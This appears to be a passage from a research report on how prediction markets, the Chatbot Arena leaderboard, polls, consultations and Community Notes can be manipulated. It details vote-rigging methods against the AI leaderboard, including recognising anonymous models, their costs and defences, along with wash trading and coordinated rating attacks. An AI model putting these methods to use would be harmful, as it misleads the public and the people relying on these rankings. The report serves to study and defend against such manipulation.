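Saguillo and colleagues studied two forms of arbitrage on Polymarket. In the first, the prices within one market don't add up to a dollar. In the second, the prices in two markets are inconsistent. For example, a contract on Team A winning might cost 40 cents while one on Team A winning by at least two goals costs 45 cents, even though the second event can't be more likely than the first. A trader can buy "yes" on the win for 40 cents and "no" on the two-goal win for 55 cents, spending 95 cents in total. If Team A wins by two or more, the first contract pays a dollar. If it fails to win, the second does. If it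 wins by exactly one goal, both pay, so the trader gets back at least a dollar in every case.

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million from the two forms of arbitrage between April 2024 and April 2025. The figure covers arbitrage by anyone, not just bots, although articles about bots often quote it. Software has an advantage because the trader has to compare thousands of related markets and complete both purchases before either price changes. If only one purchase goes through, the trader is left with an ordinary bet.

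Arbitrage makes prices consistent but not necessarily correct. Prices of 70 cents for "yes" and 30 cents for "no" add up to a dollar even if the true chance of "yes" is 50%. Someone who knows more about the event has to bet on it to correct that error.

### Wash trading and false volume

Wash trading means buying and selling without taking on real risk, usually between accounts that belong to the same person, to make a market look busy. Like a Sybil attack, it uses many false identities, but it mainly distorts trading volume. If someone sells a contract from one of their wallets to another at the current price, the volume rises while the price stays the same.

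Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched Polymarket's complete trading record for this behaviour. Their method first scores each wallet by how often it closes its positions instead of waiting for the result. Closing early does not by itself prove wash trading, because ordinary traders also do it, and automated market makers, programs that offer to both buy and sell, do it constantly. The method therefore repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score according to the scores of the wallets it trades with. Wash traders' scores stay high because they trade mostly with one another. The method then flags trades between high-scoring wallets.

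The method flagged nearly 25% of all volume up to early October 2025 and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets. The share varied greatly over time, from nearly 60% at the peak in December 2024 to less than 5% in May 2025 and about 20% in early October. It also varied by subject:

| Type of market | Share of volume flagged as likely wash trading |
|---|---|
| Sports | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
| Politics | 12% |
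| Cryptocurrency | 3% |

If 60% of reported volume is fake, the reported figure is two and a half times the real one. In one week of March 2025, the method flagged 95% of the volume in election markets, which would make the reported figure twenty times the real one.

These are estimates, because nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against, but other evidence supports them. The researchers found clusters of wallets, some with tens of thousands of members, that traded almost entirely among themselves. Some of the wallets had similar display names or had sent money directly to one another. Clusters of wash traders also tended to lose money overall, because outsiders occasionally took one of their orders.

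Traders expected Polymarket to issue its own cryptocurrency and give it to active users, so they probably traded to look active. They were probably not trying to influence opinions about an election. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, so using extra wallets cost almost nothing.

They may have done so anyway, because many readers take high volume to mean that a price reflects the judgement of a large crowd. Polymarket's home page also ranks markets by 24-hour volume by default, so false trades can draw attention to a market. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. A journalist who quotes Polymarket's odds should not cite volume as evidence that they are reliable.

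Wash trading on Polymarket became more expensive when the platform introduced its first fees on 7 January 2026, after the period that Sirolly and colleagues studied. In Bitquery's data, traders paid about $346 million in fees on $34 billion of trades, or about 1%. At that rate, faking $1 million of volume would cost about $10,000, though a wash trader on both sides of a trade might get some of it back through Polymarket's rebates to market makers. But according to Burch, when Polymarket extended its fees in March 2026, it left markets on geopolitics and world events free. Wash trading therefore stayed cheap in some of the markets that news organisations are most likely to quote.

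### A field experiment on moving prices

A manipulator may want to change the price itself, for example to make a candidate look more popular. Many economists have argued that this cannot work for long, because other traders will profit by pushing the price back. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this claim on Manifold, a site where people trade with a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations.

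The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet on "yes" in the first group until the price had risen by five percentage points, bet on "no" in the second until it had fallen by five, and left the third alone. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the ten-point gap between the first two groups would have disappeared.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups | Share of the change undone |
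|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the price change remained after two months. Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the change in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, compared with 23% in other markets. This second difference is less certain because only about 9% of the markets were on Metaculus, but it is plausible, since traders who can look up an independent estimate have less reason to believe a manipulated price.

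The markets were small, with 27 traders on average at the time of the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market in which the bet would have cost more than about $2 at Manifold's exchange rate. In a follow-up, they moved the price by four points in each of 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Each move cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. Traders undid a substantial part of the change over six days, but a gap remained on every day.

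Nobody has run the same experiment on a large Polymarket or Kalshi market. Those have more traders, who should correct the price faster. But Rasooly and Rozzi's theoretical model suggests that a price change of a given size could last longer in a high-value market, because reversing it takes more money and a very expensive bet looks as though it comes from someone well informed.

Bots did not solve the problem on Manifold, even though they did much of the trading there and tried to exploit wrong prices. Valory's chief executive argues that AI agents will improve small markets because they can research questions that people don't bother to research. This is plausible, and today's agents are much more capable than the bots of early 2024. Repeating the experiment would be an easy way to test the claim.

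### What it costs to move a price

Some prediction markets set their prices with a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Polymarket and Kalshi use order books instead, but the formula is a convenient way to see how the cost of manipulation depends on the size of the market. To raise the price from p to p′, a trader has to pay

cost = b · ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is an amount of money that the operator chooses. A larger b makes the price harder to move.

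With b = $1,000, raising the price from 50% to 60% costs 1,000 × ln(0.5/0.4), or $223. The manipulator receives about 405 "yes" contracts, each worth a dollar if the event happens. If the true chance is 50%, the contracts are worth about $203 on average, so the expected loss is about $20. The manipulator gains $182 if the event happens and loses $223 if it doesn't.

| Price raised from 50% to | Money needed | Expected loss if 50% was right |
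|---|---|---|
| 55% | $105 | $5 |
| 60% | $223 | $20 |
| 70% | $511 | $87 |
| 90% | $1,609 | $511 |

Small price changes are especially cheap to make, since doubling the change from five points to ten roughly quadruples the expected loss. They are also less likely to look suspicious, which Rasooly and Rozzi suggest may be why their own changes lasted.

All these amounts are proportional to b. In a market a tenth of the size, with b = $100, the same ten-point change takes $22, and the trader loses about $2 on average. With b = $100,000, it takes about $22,300 and the average loss is about $2,000, which a well-funded campaign could still afford.

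Manipulation can cost much more if other traders respond. If they push the price back to 50% every day for a month and the manipulator raises it to 60% again each time, the manipulator needs about $6,700 in total and should expect to lose about $600. The amount of money in a market therefore protects it less when no one is watching for manipulation and correcting the price.

In an order book, the cost of pushing up the price depends on how many contracts other traders are offering for sale. Suppose they are offering 2,000 contracts at prices between 50 and 60 cents, averaging 55 cents. Buying them all costs $1,100, with an expected loss of $100 if the true chance is 50%. If they are offering only 200 at the same average price, buying them all costs $110 and the expected loss is $10. Automated market makers raise this cost by keeping more offers in the book, but they can withdraw those offers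 instantly.

Total trading on the exchanges is a poor guide to how easily someone could move a particular price. Together they handled about $24 billion in trades in April 2026, roughly five times as much as seven months earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Volume then doubled, mostly because of sports, according to *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Politics has made up only 4% of Kalshi's volume since July 2024. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported in June that patchy trading in markets on financial events gave trades an outsize effect on prices. Central-bank researchers study markets of this kind, such as those on interest rates and inflation.

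Someone who quotes a market price could guard against brief manipulation by averaging the price over several days and checking how far a $1,000 trade would move it. An average would not have helped much on Manifold, where the price changes lasted for weeks. Comparing the price with forecasts and with prices on other exchanges is a better check, unless they all depend on the same bad information, such as a poll contaminated by AI respondents.

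### Agents that share a model or copy the price

A market can correct individual mistakes because different traders make different ones. AI agents may weaken this correction if many of them use the same language model. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade Kalshi contracts, as Grigera Naón reported in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026). If a thousand customers ask agents running on one model about the same event, and the model is wrong about how the contract settles, those customers may all make the same bad bet.

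Averages show how much this could matter. Suppose that each of n traders makes an error with a typical size of s, and that the correlation between any two traders' errors is r. The typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 1,000 traders each have a typical error of ten points and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 0.3 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is off by about 7 points, and adding more traders barely helps. A market price isn't a simple average, and a trader who spots the mistake can profit by betting against it, but that trader needs enough money to outweigh the agents' bets.

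Nobody appears to have measured how often agents on these exchanges make the same mistake. Researchers could start by giving several models the same contracts and comparing their errors, which would show how much using different models reduces shared errors.

Agents could also make manipulation last longer by treating the current price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a false price persists longer when traders adjust their own estimates towards it, and the market never recovers if they adopt it entirely. An agent that looks up the odds before making its forecast would behave somewhat like these traders. Public's customers can have agents use prediction-market prices as signals for their other investments. This could give a manipulator a new reason to spend money on a false price, if the false price led agents to buy or sell something more valuable.

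### Rules on automated trading

Both exchanges accept trades from software. Polymarket provides an interface for programs, and its scheme for outside developers included 231 registered tools in early 2026, according to Armani. Some of these tools trade fully automatically, while others let a person place a bet with one tap in a messaging app, so it is often impossible to tell from the trading record whether a person or a program made the decision.

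US law prohibits wash trading, whether a person or a program places the order. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, but someone who owns two wallets can still trade between them.

From 29 January 2027, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, will require prediction markets to follow the reporting system for futures and collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to find one person trading through several accounts. It will be less useful for catching separate people who secretly cooperate. Sirolly and colleagues note that such cooperation is hard to detect even on exchanges that verify their customers.

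The CFTC has also addressed contracts whose outcome one person can control. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that in September 2026 it warned exchanges about bets on whether someone will say a certain word, meet someone or attend an event. Exchanges must address the higher risk of manipulation before listing such contracts. More traders or better bots would not prevent this manipulation, because a speaker who has bet on a word can simply say it. On 4 December the CFTC approved a rule on contracts involving certain listed activities, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule concerns which contracts are in the public interest, not whether software may trade them.

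These rules do not cover most trading on Polymarket. The CFTC regulates its US exchange, which handled $1.3 billion of trades in April 2026, but not its international exchange, which handled $9 billion. Researchers found the wash trading on the international exchange, and readers in the United States can see its prices whether or not they may trade there.

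## The Chatbot Arena ranking and other votes used to govern AI

Polymarket settles some of its contracts on the result of an online vote. One pays out on whichever company comes first in the Chatbot Arena ranking, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Researchers have shown in simulations that false votes could change the ranking, but there is no confirmed case of this. Polls, government consultations and public-input exercises about AI have similar weaknesses, and there also appears to be no documented case of AI agents changing a result.

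### How votes become a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor types a request, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after that don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena gives each model a rating, R. The chance that model i beats model j is

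1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of contests, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. Arena calculates all the ratings together using the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely.

Suppose two models have met 1,000 times and one leads the other by 10 rating points. The leader has won about 514 contests and the other about 486, so 29 extra votes for the trailing model would reverse their order if no other contests counted. As in Westwood's election polls, the lead is well within the margin of error, which is about three percentage points on a win rate after 1,000 contests.

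Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the margins of error, which people ignore when they report only the top model.

A few honest votes can also change the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model. Such upsets have a large effect on the ratings because the formula assigns them a low probability.

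### Who relies on the ranking

The ranking affects which AI systems succeed, though it is not a regulatory test. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings influence which models people use, which companies get funding and how much developers earn. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers. In June 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million.

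A developer therefore has a commercial reason to want a higher rank, and a Polymarket trader may have a financial one. The trader is like a speaker who has bet on what they will say, except that the trader would need enough votes to change the ranking.

### Simulations of vote rigging

In 2025, two teams tested how many false votes it would take to change the Chatbot Arena ranking. Both used a record of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, so the tests did not affect the real ranking.

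Because the answers are anonymous, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote them. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that fairly simple software could recognise most target models' answers with about 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attacker who voted for the target whenever the software recognised it and otherwise did not vote.

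| Change in rank | False votes | Contests entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of contests is much larger because each model appears in only about one in 65. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's ranking by voting in contests without that model, because a model's rating depends on its opponents' ratings. If model A beats model C 60% of the time, the formula puts A about 70 points above C, so anything that raises C's rating tends to raise A's too.

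With 20,000 false votes, this approach moved models up by about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target. Min and colleagues found that hundreds of votes could produce a smaller gain. These results assume that the attacker knows which models are competing. When the simulation hid the names in half the contests, the gain fell to four to six places. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes from other users made little difference.

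A more realistic test covered 25 models and used software to guess their names. One version of the method raised models by an average of about five places, and another by about three. The four models being promoted started between 11th and 21st, so the results show that rigging can improve a middling rank but not that it would put a model first. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence about the top of the ranking.

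Fleisig and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000. They also simulated an attacker who entered copies of other models or chose requests that suited the target model. All the methods together raised a model by up to 45 places.

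The number of votes needed to rig the ranking depends on how many votes the target model and its closest rivals have, and how far apart they are. A new model may enter the ranking with only a few thousand votes, so neither these percentages nor the raw numbers are quite the right measure of how hard the present site would be to rig. The percentages make it look harder than the raw numbers do, since two percent of Arena's 82 million votes would be more than 1.6 million.

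### Defences and the operators' reply

Huang and colleagues expressed the cost of an attack as

cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of contests × cost per contest) + cost of the recognition software

They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it for the software. If the site accepted each request only once, the attacker would have to prepare new ones, at about $2.20 per contest. Moving from second to first would then cost about $99,000, and moving from fifth to first about $453,000. If the site also limited each account to 100 contests, moving from second to first would require 450 accounts. An attacker who used every contest, as Min and colleagues did, might need fewer accounts.

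The teams also tested ways of detecting false votes:

| Defence | Measured effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep abstaining or voting for a tie | Removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained | An attacker can vary the votes |
| Flag users whose votes differ from most people's | Caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent | Detection of one method fell to 20% when a fifth of its votes were ordinary |
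| Publish slightly altered ratings | Exposed attackers who copied the public ranking to look normal | The public ranking becomes less accurate |
| Discard votes for heavy underdogs | Reduced the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven at the strictest setting | Also discards honest votes |

The last defence could considerably distort the data. If a weak model wins a quarter of its contests against a strong one, the strictest setting would delete all of those wins, and the weak model would appear never to beat the strong one.

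Huang's team told Arena's operators about the problem in August 2024, and Min's team contacted them a month later. The operators worked with Huang's team on defences, and the published version of the team's paper lists two of Arena's founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, as co-authors. Arena already limited how often people could vote, looked for malicious users and used Cloudflare to block bots. It was also adding reCAPTCHA and a login. In a note in the paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking.

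That note is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a successful attacker would have avoided detection. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged Arena's votes and made at least $10,000 by betting on the ranking. The operators replied that their protections would have filtered out the votes. Neither account appears to have been independently confirmed.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge the current defences. Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA missed most of the agent runs in the survey tests by Rilla's team. In an older version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised an optional login, but an optional login does not limit the number of identities. In its current FAQ, Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like, and its April 2026 policy covers how it lists and samples models but not how it checks voters. Arena may have good reasons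 to keep the details of its checks private, but it could publish how many votes it rejects.

### Private tests and later changes

The best-documented distortions of the ranking involve developers rather than fake voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

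Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. In its reply, Arena denied favouring large companies and pointed out that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity to test. This answers the complaint about unequal access better than the one about exaggerated scores.

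Meta's public entry caused a separate dispute in April 2025. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the version Meta released to the public.

Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. The new votes remove any advantage that came from a lucky score, but not the advantage of a version that voters really prefer. Arena also requires a developer that gets an early public score to confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

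Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further changes in 2026. Since May, the ranking has included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into contests between two models. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so it adjusted the ratings for both biases. The extra votes should make the ranking harder to rig. In June, Arena launched a separate ranking of AI agents that also uses behaviour, such as whether people download the files an agent makes. This ranking measures more than a preference between two texts, but an attacker who can fake votes might also be able to fake downloads.

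### Polls on AI regulation

Campaigners often cite polls when legislators debate AI laws. In July 2023, YouGov polled about 1,000 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. 72% preferred to slow down AI development. YouGov drew the respondents from its opt-in panel and weighted the sample to resemble US voters. Supporters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, cited later polls by the same institute.

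The withdrawn churchgoing survey shows that YouGov's checks on respondents can fail. But even if every false respondent wanted to slow down, they would have had to make up 44% of the sample to turn an even split among real voters into a figure of 72%, which is very unlikely. The wording of the question is a more plausible source of error, particularly when a campaign group commissions the poll.

Pew also found support for regulation when it surveyed a random sample of 5,410 US adults from its panel in August 2024. In that survey, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. Pew asked a different question, so its result does not confirm the 72%, but it makes it hard to attribute the general support for regulation to bots. False respondents are a bigger problem when a poll reports a narrow majority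 for a particular bill, or the views of a small group such as young software engineers.

### Government consultations on AI

For most consultations, governments publish questions and accept answers from anyone, without recruiting respondents. In early 2025, the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 comments from individuals, companies and campaign groups. It published the comments and released the plan that July.

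The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, received more than 11,500 responses. Ministers had preferred to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. In a progress report that December, the government said that 3% of people who used the online form supported this option, while 88% wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case.

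Those percentages describe the people who replied, not the British public. Newspapers and musicians had campaigned against the government's plan, and people whose income depended on copyright had more reason to respond. The result is therefore useful evidence of how strongly creative workers objected. A tally from an open form would be much less useful if agents had written many of the responses, but neither government appears to have published an estimate of how many responses agents wrote. As with comments on draft rules, officials could still check the facts and legal arguments in such responses, but they could not use the number of replies to tell how many musicians had responded.

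### Public input to a model's rules

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. A survey company recruited the participants to resemble the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements on the website Polis and could add their own.

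The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a constitution and used it to train a small test model. They compared this model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic did not release that model as a product, but it later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3.

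Recruiting through a survey company makes it harder to add many false participants than on an open website, but each statement received only about 34 votes on average. If 20 of 34 people agreed with a statement, seven false participants who voted against it would turn that majority into a minority. This is easier than changing the result of a one-question poll of 1,000 people, though Polis shows people different statements, so the attacker's participants might not all see the targeted one.

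There is no evidence that this happened. The exercise took place two years before Westwood published his agent, when automating such a task would have been harder. A company repeating it now would need better checks on its participants, especially if it planned to use the answers in a product. It could also rerun the analysis without suspicious participants and publish any principles that changed.

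### When a model answers questions about AI rules

When an AI agent answers a survey about AI regulation, the company that trained it may be one the law would regulate. Developers also train models in how to discuss AI and its risks. If many respondents delegate a poll to the same model, that training could shift the result even if nobody meant it to.

The direction of that shift is not obvious. One model might choose strict rules because its training emphasises caution, while another might usually choose the middle option. A developer could change either tendency in an update, and a pollster comparing results from before and after it might mistake the difference for a change in public opinion. Someone who wanted a particular result could also tell an agent how to answer, as Westwood did in his experiments.

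Pollsters can estimate how much AI agents unintentionally shift a survey's results by giving its questions to the most widely used models many times beforehand and recording the answers. Suppose 58% of real people support a rule, 90% of the models' answers do, and at most 5% of respondents delegate the survey to an agent. The contamination formula gives a maximum error of 0.05 × (90 − 58), or 1.6 points. This estimate covers only agents that answer as the models did in the test, so it would miss a campaign that gave agents its own instructions.

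Public-input exercises have a further problem because their results can shape the next model. If models supply some of the answers, a company that believes it is training on public opinion is partly training on its previous model's opinions. Suppose a share c of the answers comes from the current model and the company trains the next one to match the combined result. Each round then multiplies the gap between the model and the public by c. If c is 10%, one round removes 90% of the gap, but if c is 60%, more than a fifth of the gap remains after three rounds.

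This calculation assumes that the public's views stay the same. People who regularly ask chatbots about AI policy may adopt the views in the answers, and then even a survey with no false or delegated responses would partly reflect chatbot output. Identity checks cannot detect that influence, because the respondents are real people giving their own opinions.

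## Community Notes, quadratic voting and proof of personhood

An organisation that can't keep false or automated votes out of a ballot can still change how much each vote counts, as pollsters do when they weight a sample. Community Notes, the correction system on X, gives the most weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Quadratic voting charges more for each extra vote. Proof of personhood ties each account to a unique human, so that nobody has more than one.

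### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers rate each proposed correction, or note, as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the software predicts the rating user u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
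- i_u is how generous this particular rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, after allowing for everything else.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they clash.

The software computes the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without using any left or right labels, and in practice these viewpoints correspond closely to politics. X shows a note to everyone if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions.

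Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 call a note helpful and 10 raters with a viewpoint of +0.5 call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9, but the software in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5, and uses its height at the midpoint, which is 0.5. If μ + i_u is 0.35, the note's score is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, so X doesn't show it. A second note has only ten raters on each side, but nine on each side call it helpful. Its line is flat at 0.9, so its score is 0.55.

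These scores leave out the penalty, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes as equivalent to starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. The penalty multiplies the second note's score by 20/29, which lowers it to 0.38, just too low to pass. With 24 ratings in the same proportions, the note would reach 0.40. X publishes about one note in ten. Laprevotte found that about a third of the notes that failed only on score would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they had, but most never do, because raters move on within days.

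Requiring agreement across viewpoints also keeps accurate notes off partisan posts. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta recalls false claims that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers quickly rebutted the claims, and people and AI writers proposed notes, but no note won enough support. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which 93.1% of the false claims about the November 2026 midterms had no visible note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined 1.9 million notes, using political data on 13 countries, and concluded that *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*.

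### AI writers and human raters

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025), Li, De and colleagues, including three members of X's Community Notes team, proposed letting AI write notes while only humans rated them. They argued that people's trust in a note depends more on who rates it than on who writes it. They also wanted to use the ratings to train models to write notes that both sides accept.

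They warned that such models might become good at writing notes that are persuasive but wrong. They also feared that AI notes would all sound alike, human writers would lose interest, and raters would have too many notes to read.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. A new AI writer must pass automated quality checks on 50 notes before raters see its work. X then limits how many notes it can submit a day, based on how raters received its earlier ones. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

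Indicator thought at the time that hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts. In September, X's own engineers described the Community Writer, a program that had produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones in June (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). DiResta and Indicator's editors reported in *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (2026) that X's six accounts wrote 55% of visible notes in September and more than 90% of all AI notes.

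Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether X shows a larger share of AI notes than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US think tank R Street, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that X showed 13% of the AI writer's notes and 18% of human notes.

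R Street counted all human notes, including those on posts that few people saw, whereas AI writers could write notes only on posts that users had flagged in some way. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but the human notes usually came first and had more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for the AI notes). When they counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Raters therefore seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones.

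Helpfulness ratings are evidence of approval rather than accuracy, so it is hard to rule out persuasive but wrong notes with ratings alone. X trains its AI note writer on what raters have found helpful and uses another model to discard drafts that raters would probably reject. Both steps improve accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it. An independent check of a random sample of AI notes would be a better test of accuracy.

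Despite the warnings, AI did not seem to be driving human writers away by March 2026. They submitted between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout R Street's study. Raters were already overloaded, and the share of notes waiting for more ratings has stayed at around 88% for three years. Notes by X's AI writer received only 22% of ratings in June, partly because it deletes those with poor early ratings.

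Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day grew by 86% in a year, and emphasise that human raters still decide which ones appear. But raters can choose only among the notes that have been written, and in June no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that showed one. DiResta and her co-authors argue that X has taken back much of the power the system was supposed to give users. X says its AI writer follows the same rules as any other writer, but the company can use its own models and data without paying for them. The AI writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 shown, and an unpaid volunteer could hardly afford to do the same.

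### Coordinated raters

Writing a note does not count as a vote, so the scheme's security depends on the ratings. Someone with many accounts could try to make a bad note appear to have support from both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming Consensus* on copies of X's public data. They found that accounts could build rating histories that made them appear to disagree with one another, and then all support the same note.

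Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when the attacker could use only the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts had achieved. No note that raters had already judged unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few added ratings.

Each account needs a phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating takes about five cents' worth of a person's time. Rating one note from ten accounts therefore costs about $30.50. This estimate covers only the basic formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes, and requires helpful ratings from both sides.

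Selvam and colleagues also helped X add a defence that works like a pollster's random sample. X asks some contributors to rate a note and calculates a separate score from their answers. If that score differs too much from the overall one, X does not show the note. Attackers can choose which notes to rate, but not which ones X asks them to rate. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000. Four of the seven authors work for X, so outside tests of the defence would be useful. X publishes the code and data needed to run them.

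Attackers can also vote good notes down. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing. When about 12% of raters marked down every note they thought helpful, even without coordinating, the software published no helpful notes. The filter that removes unreliable raters failed at that point because the bad raters had changed the consensus it used to judge them.

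The real system has around 1.5 million raters, so 12% would be 180,000 accounts. A campaign against a few notes needs far fewer, because its accounts only have to be a large enough share of the people who rate those notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority of users cast a disproportionate share of ratings. X therefore recalculates scores without the most active 0.1%.

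Indicator found one probable real case, a coordinated effort that appears to have reduced the number of visible notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. It could not tell who was responsible. People can organise such a campaign without AI, but agents would make it easier to maintain hundreds of plausible rating histories. X offers no official way for software to submit ratings, but that would do little to stop an agent that can operate a browser.

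### Quadratic voting depends on identity

In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, and n votes for an option cost n² credits. The first vote costs one credit, the second costs three more and the tenth costs 19 more. Someone with 100 credits can buy ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four issues. People who care strongly about one issue can therefore outvote a larger number who barely care, but doing so uses many of their credits.

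The rising price applies to each account, so it disappears if one person has many. One person with 100 credits buys ten votes. The same person with 100 false identities and one credit in each buys 100. In general, dividing C credits equally among m accounts gives

votes = m × √(C/m) = √(m × C)

so the number of votes grows with the square root of the number of accounts. If credits were ordinary votes at a fixed price, splitting them up would gain nothing. The feature that limits the influence of a large budget is what makes false identities valuable.

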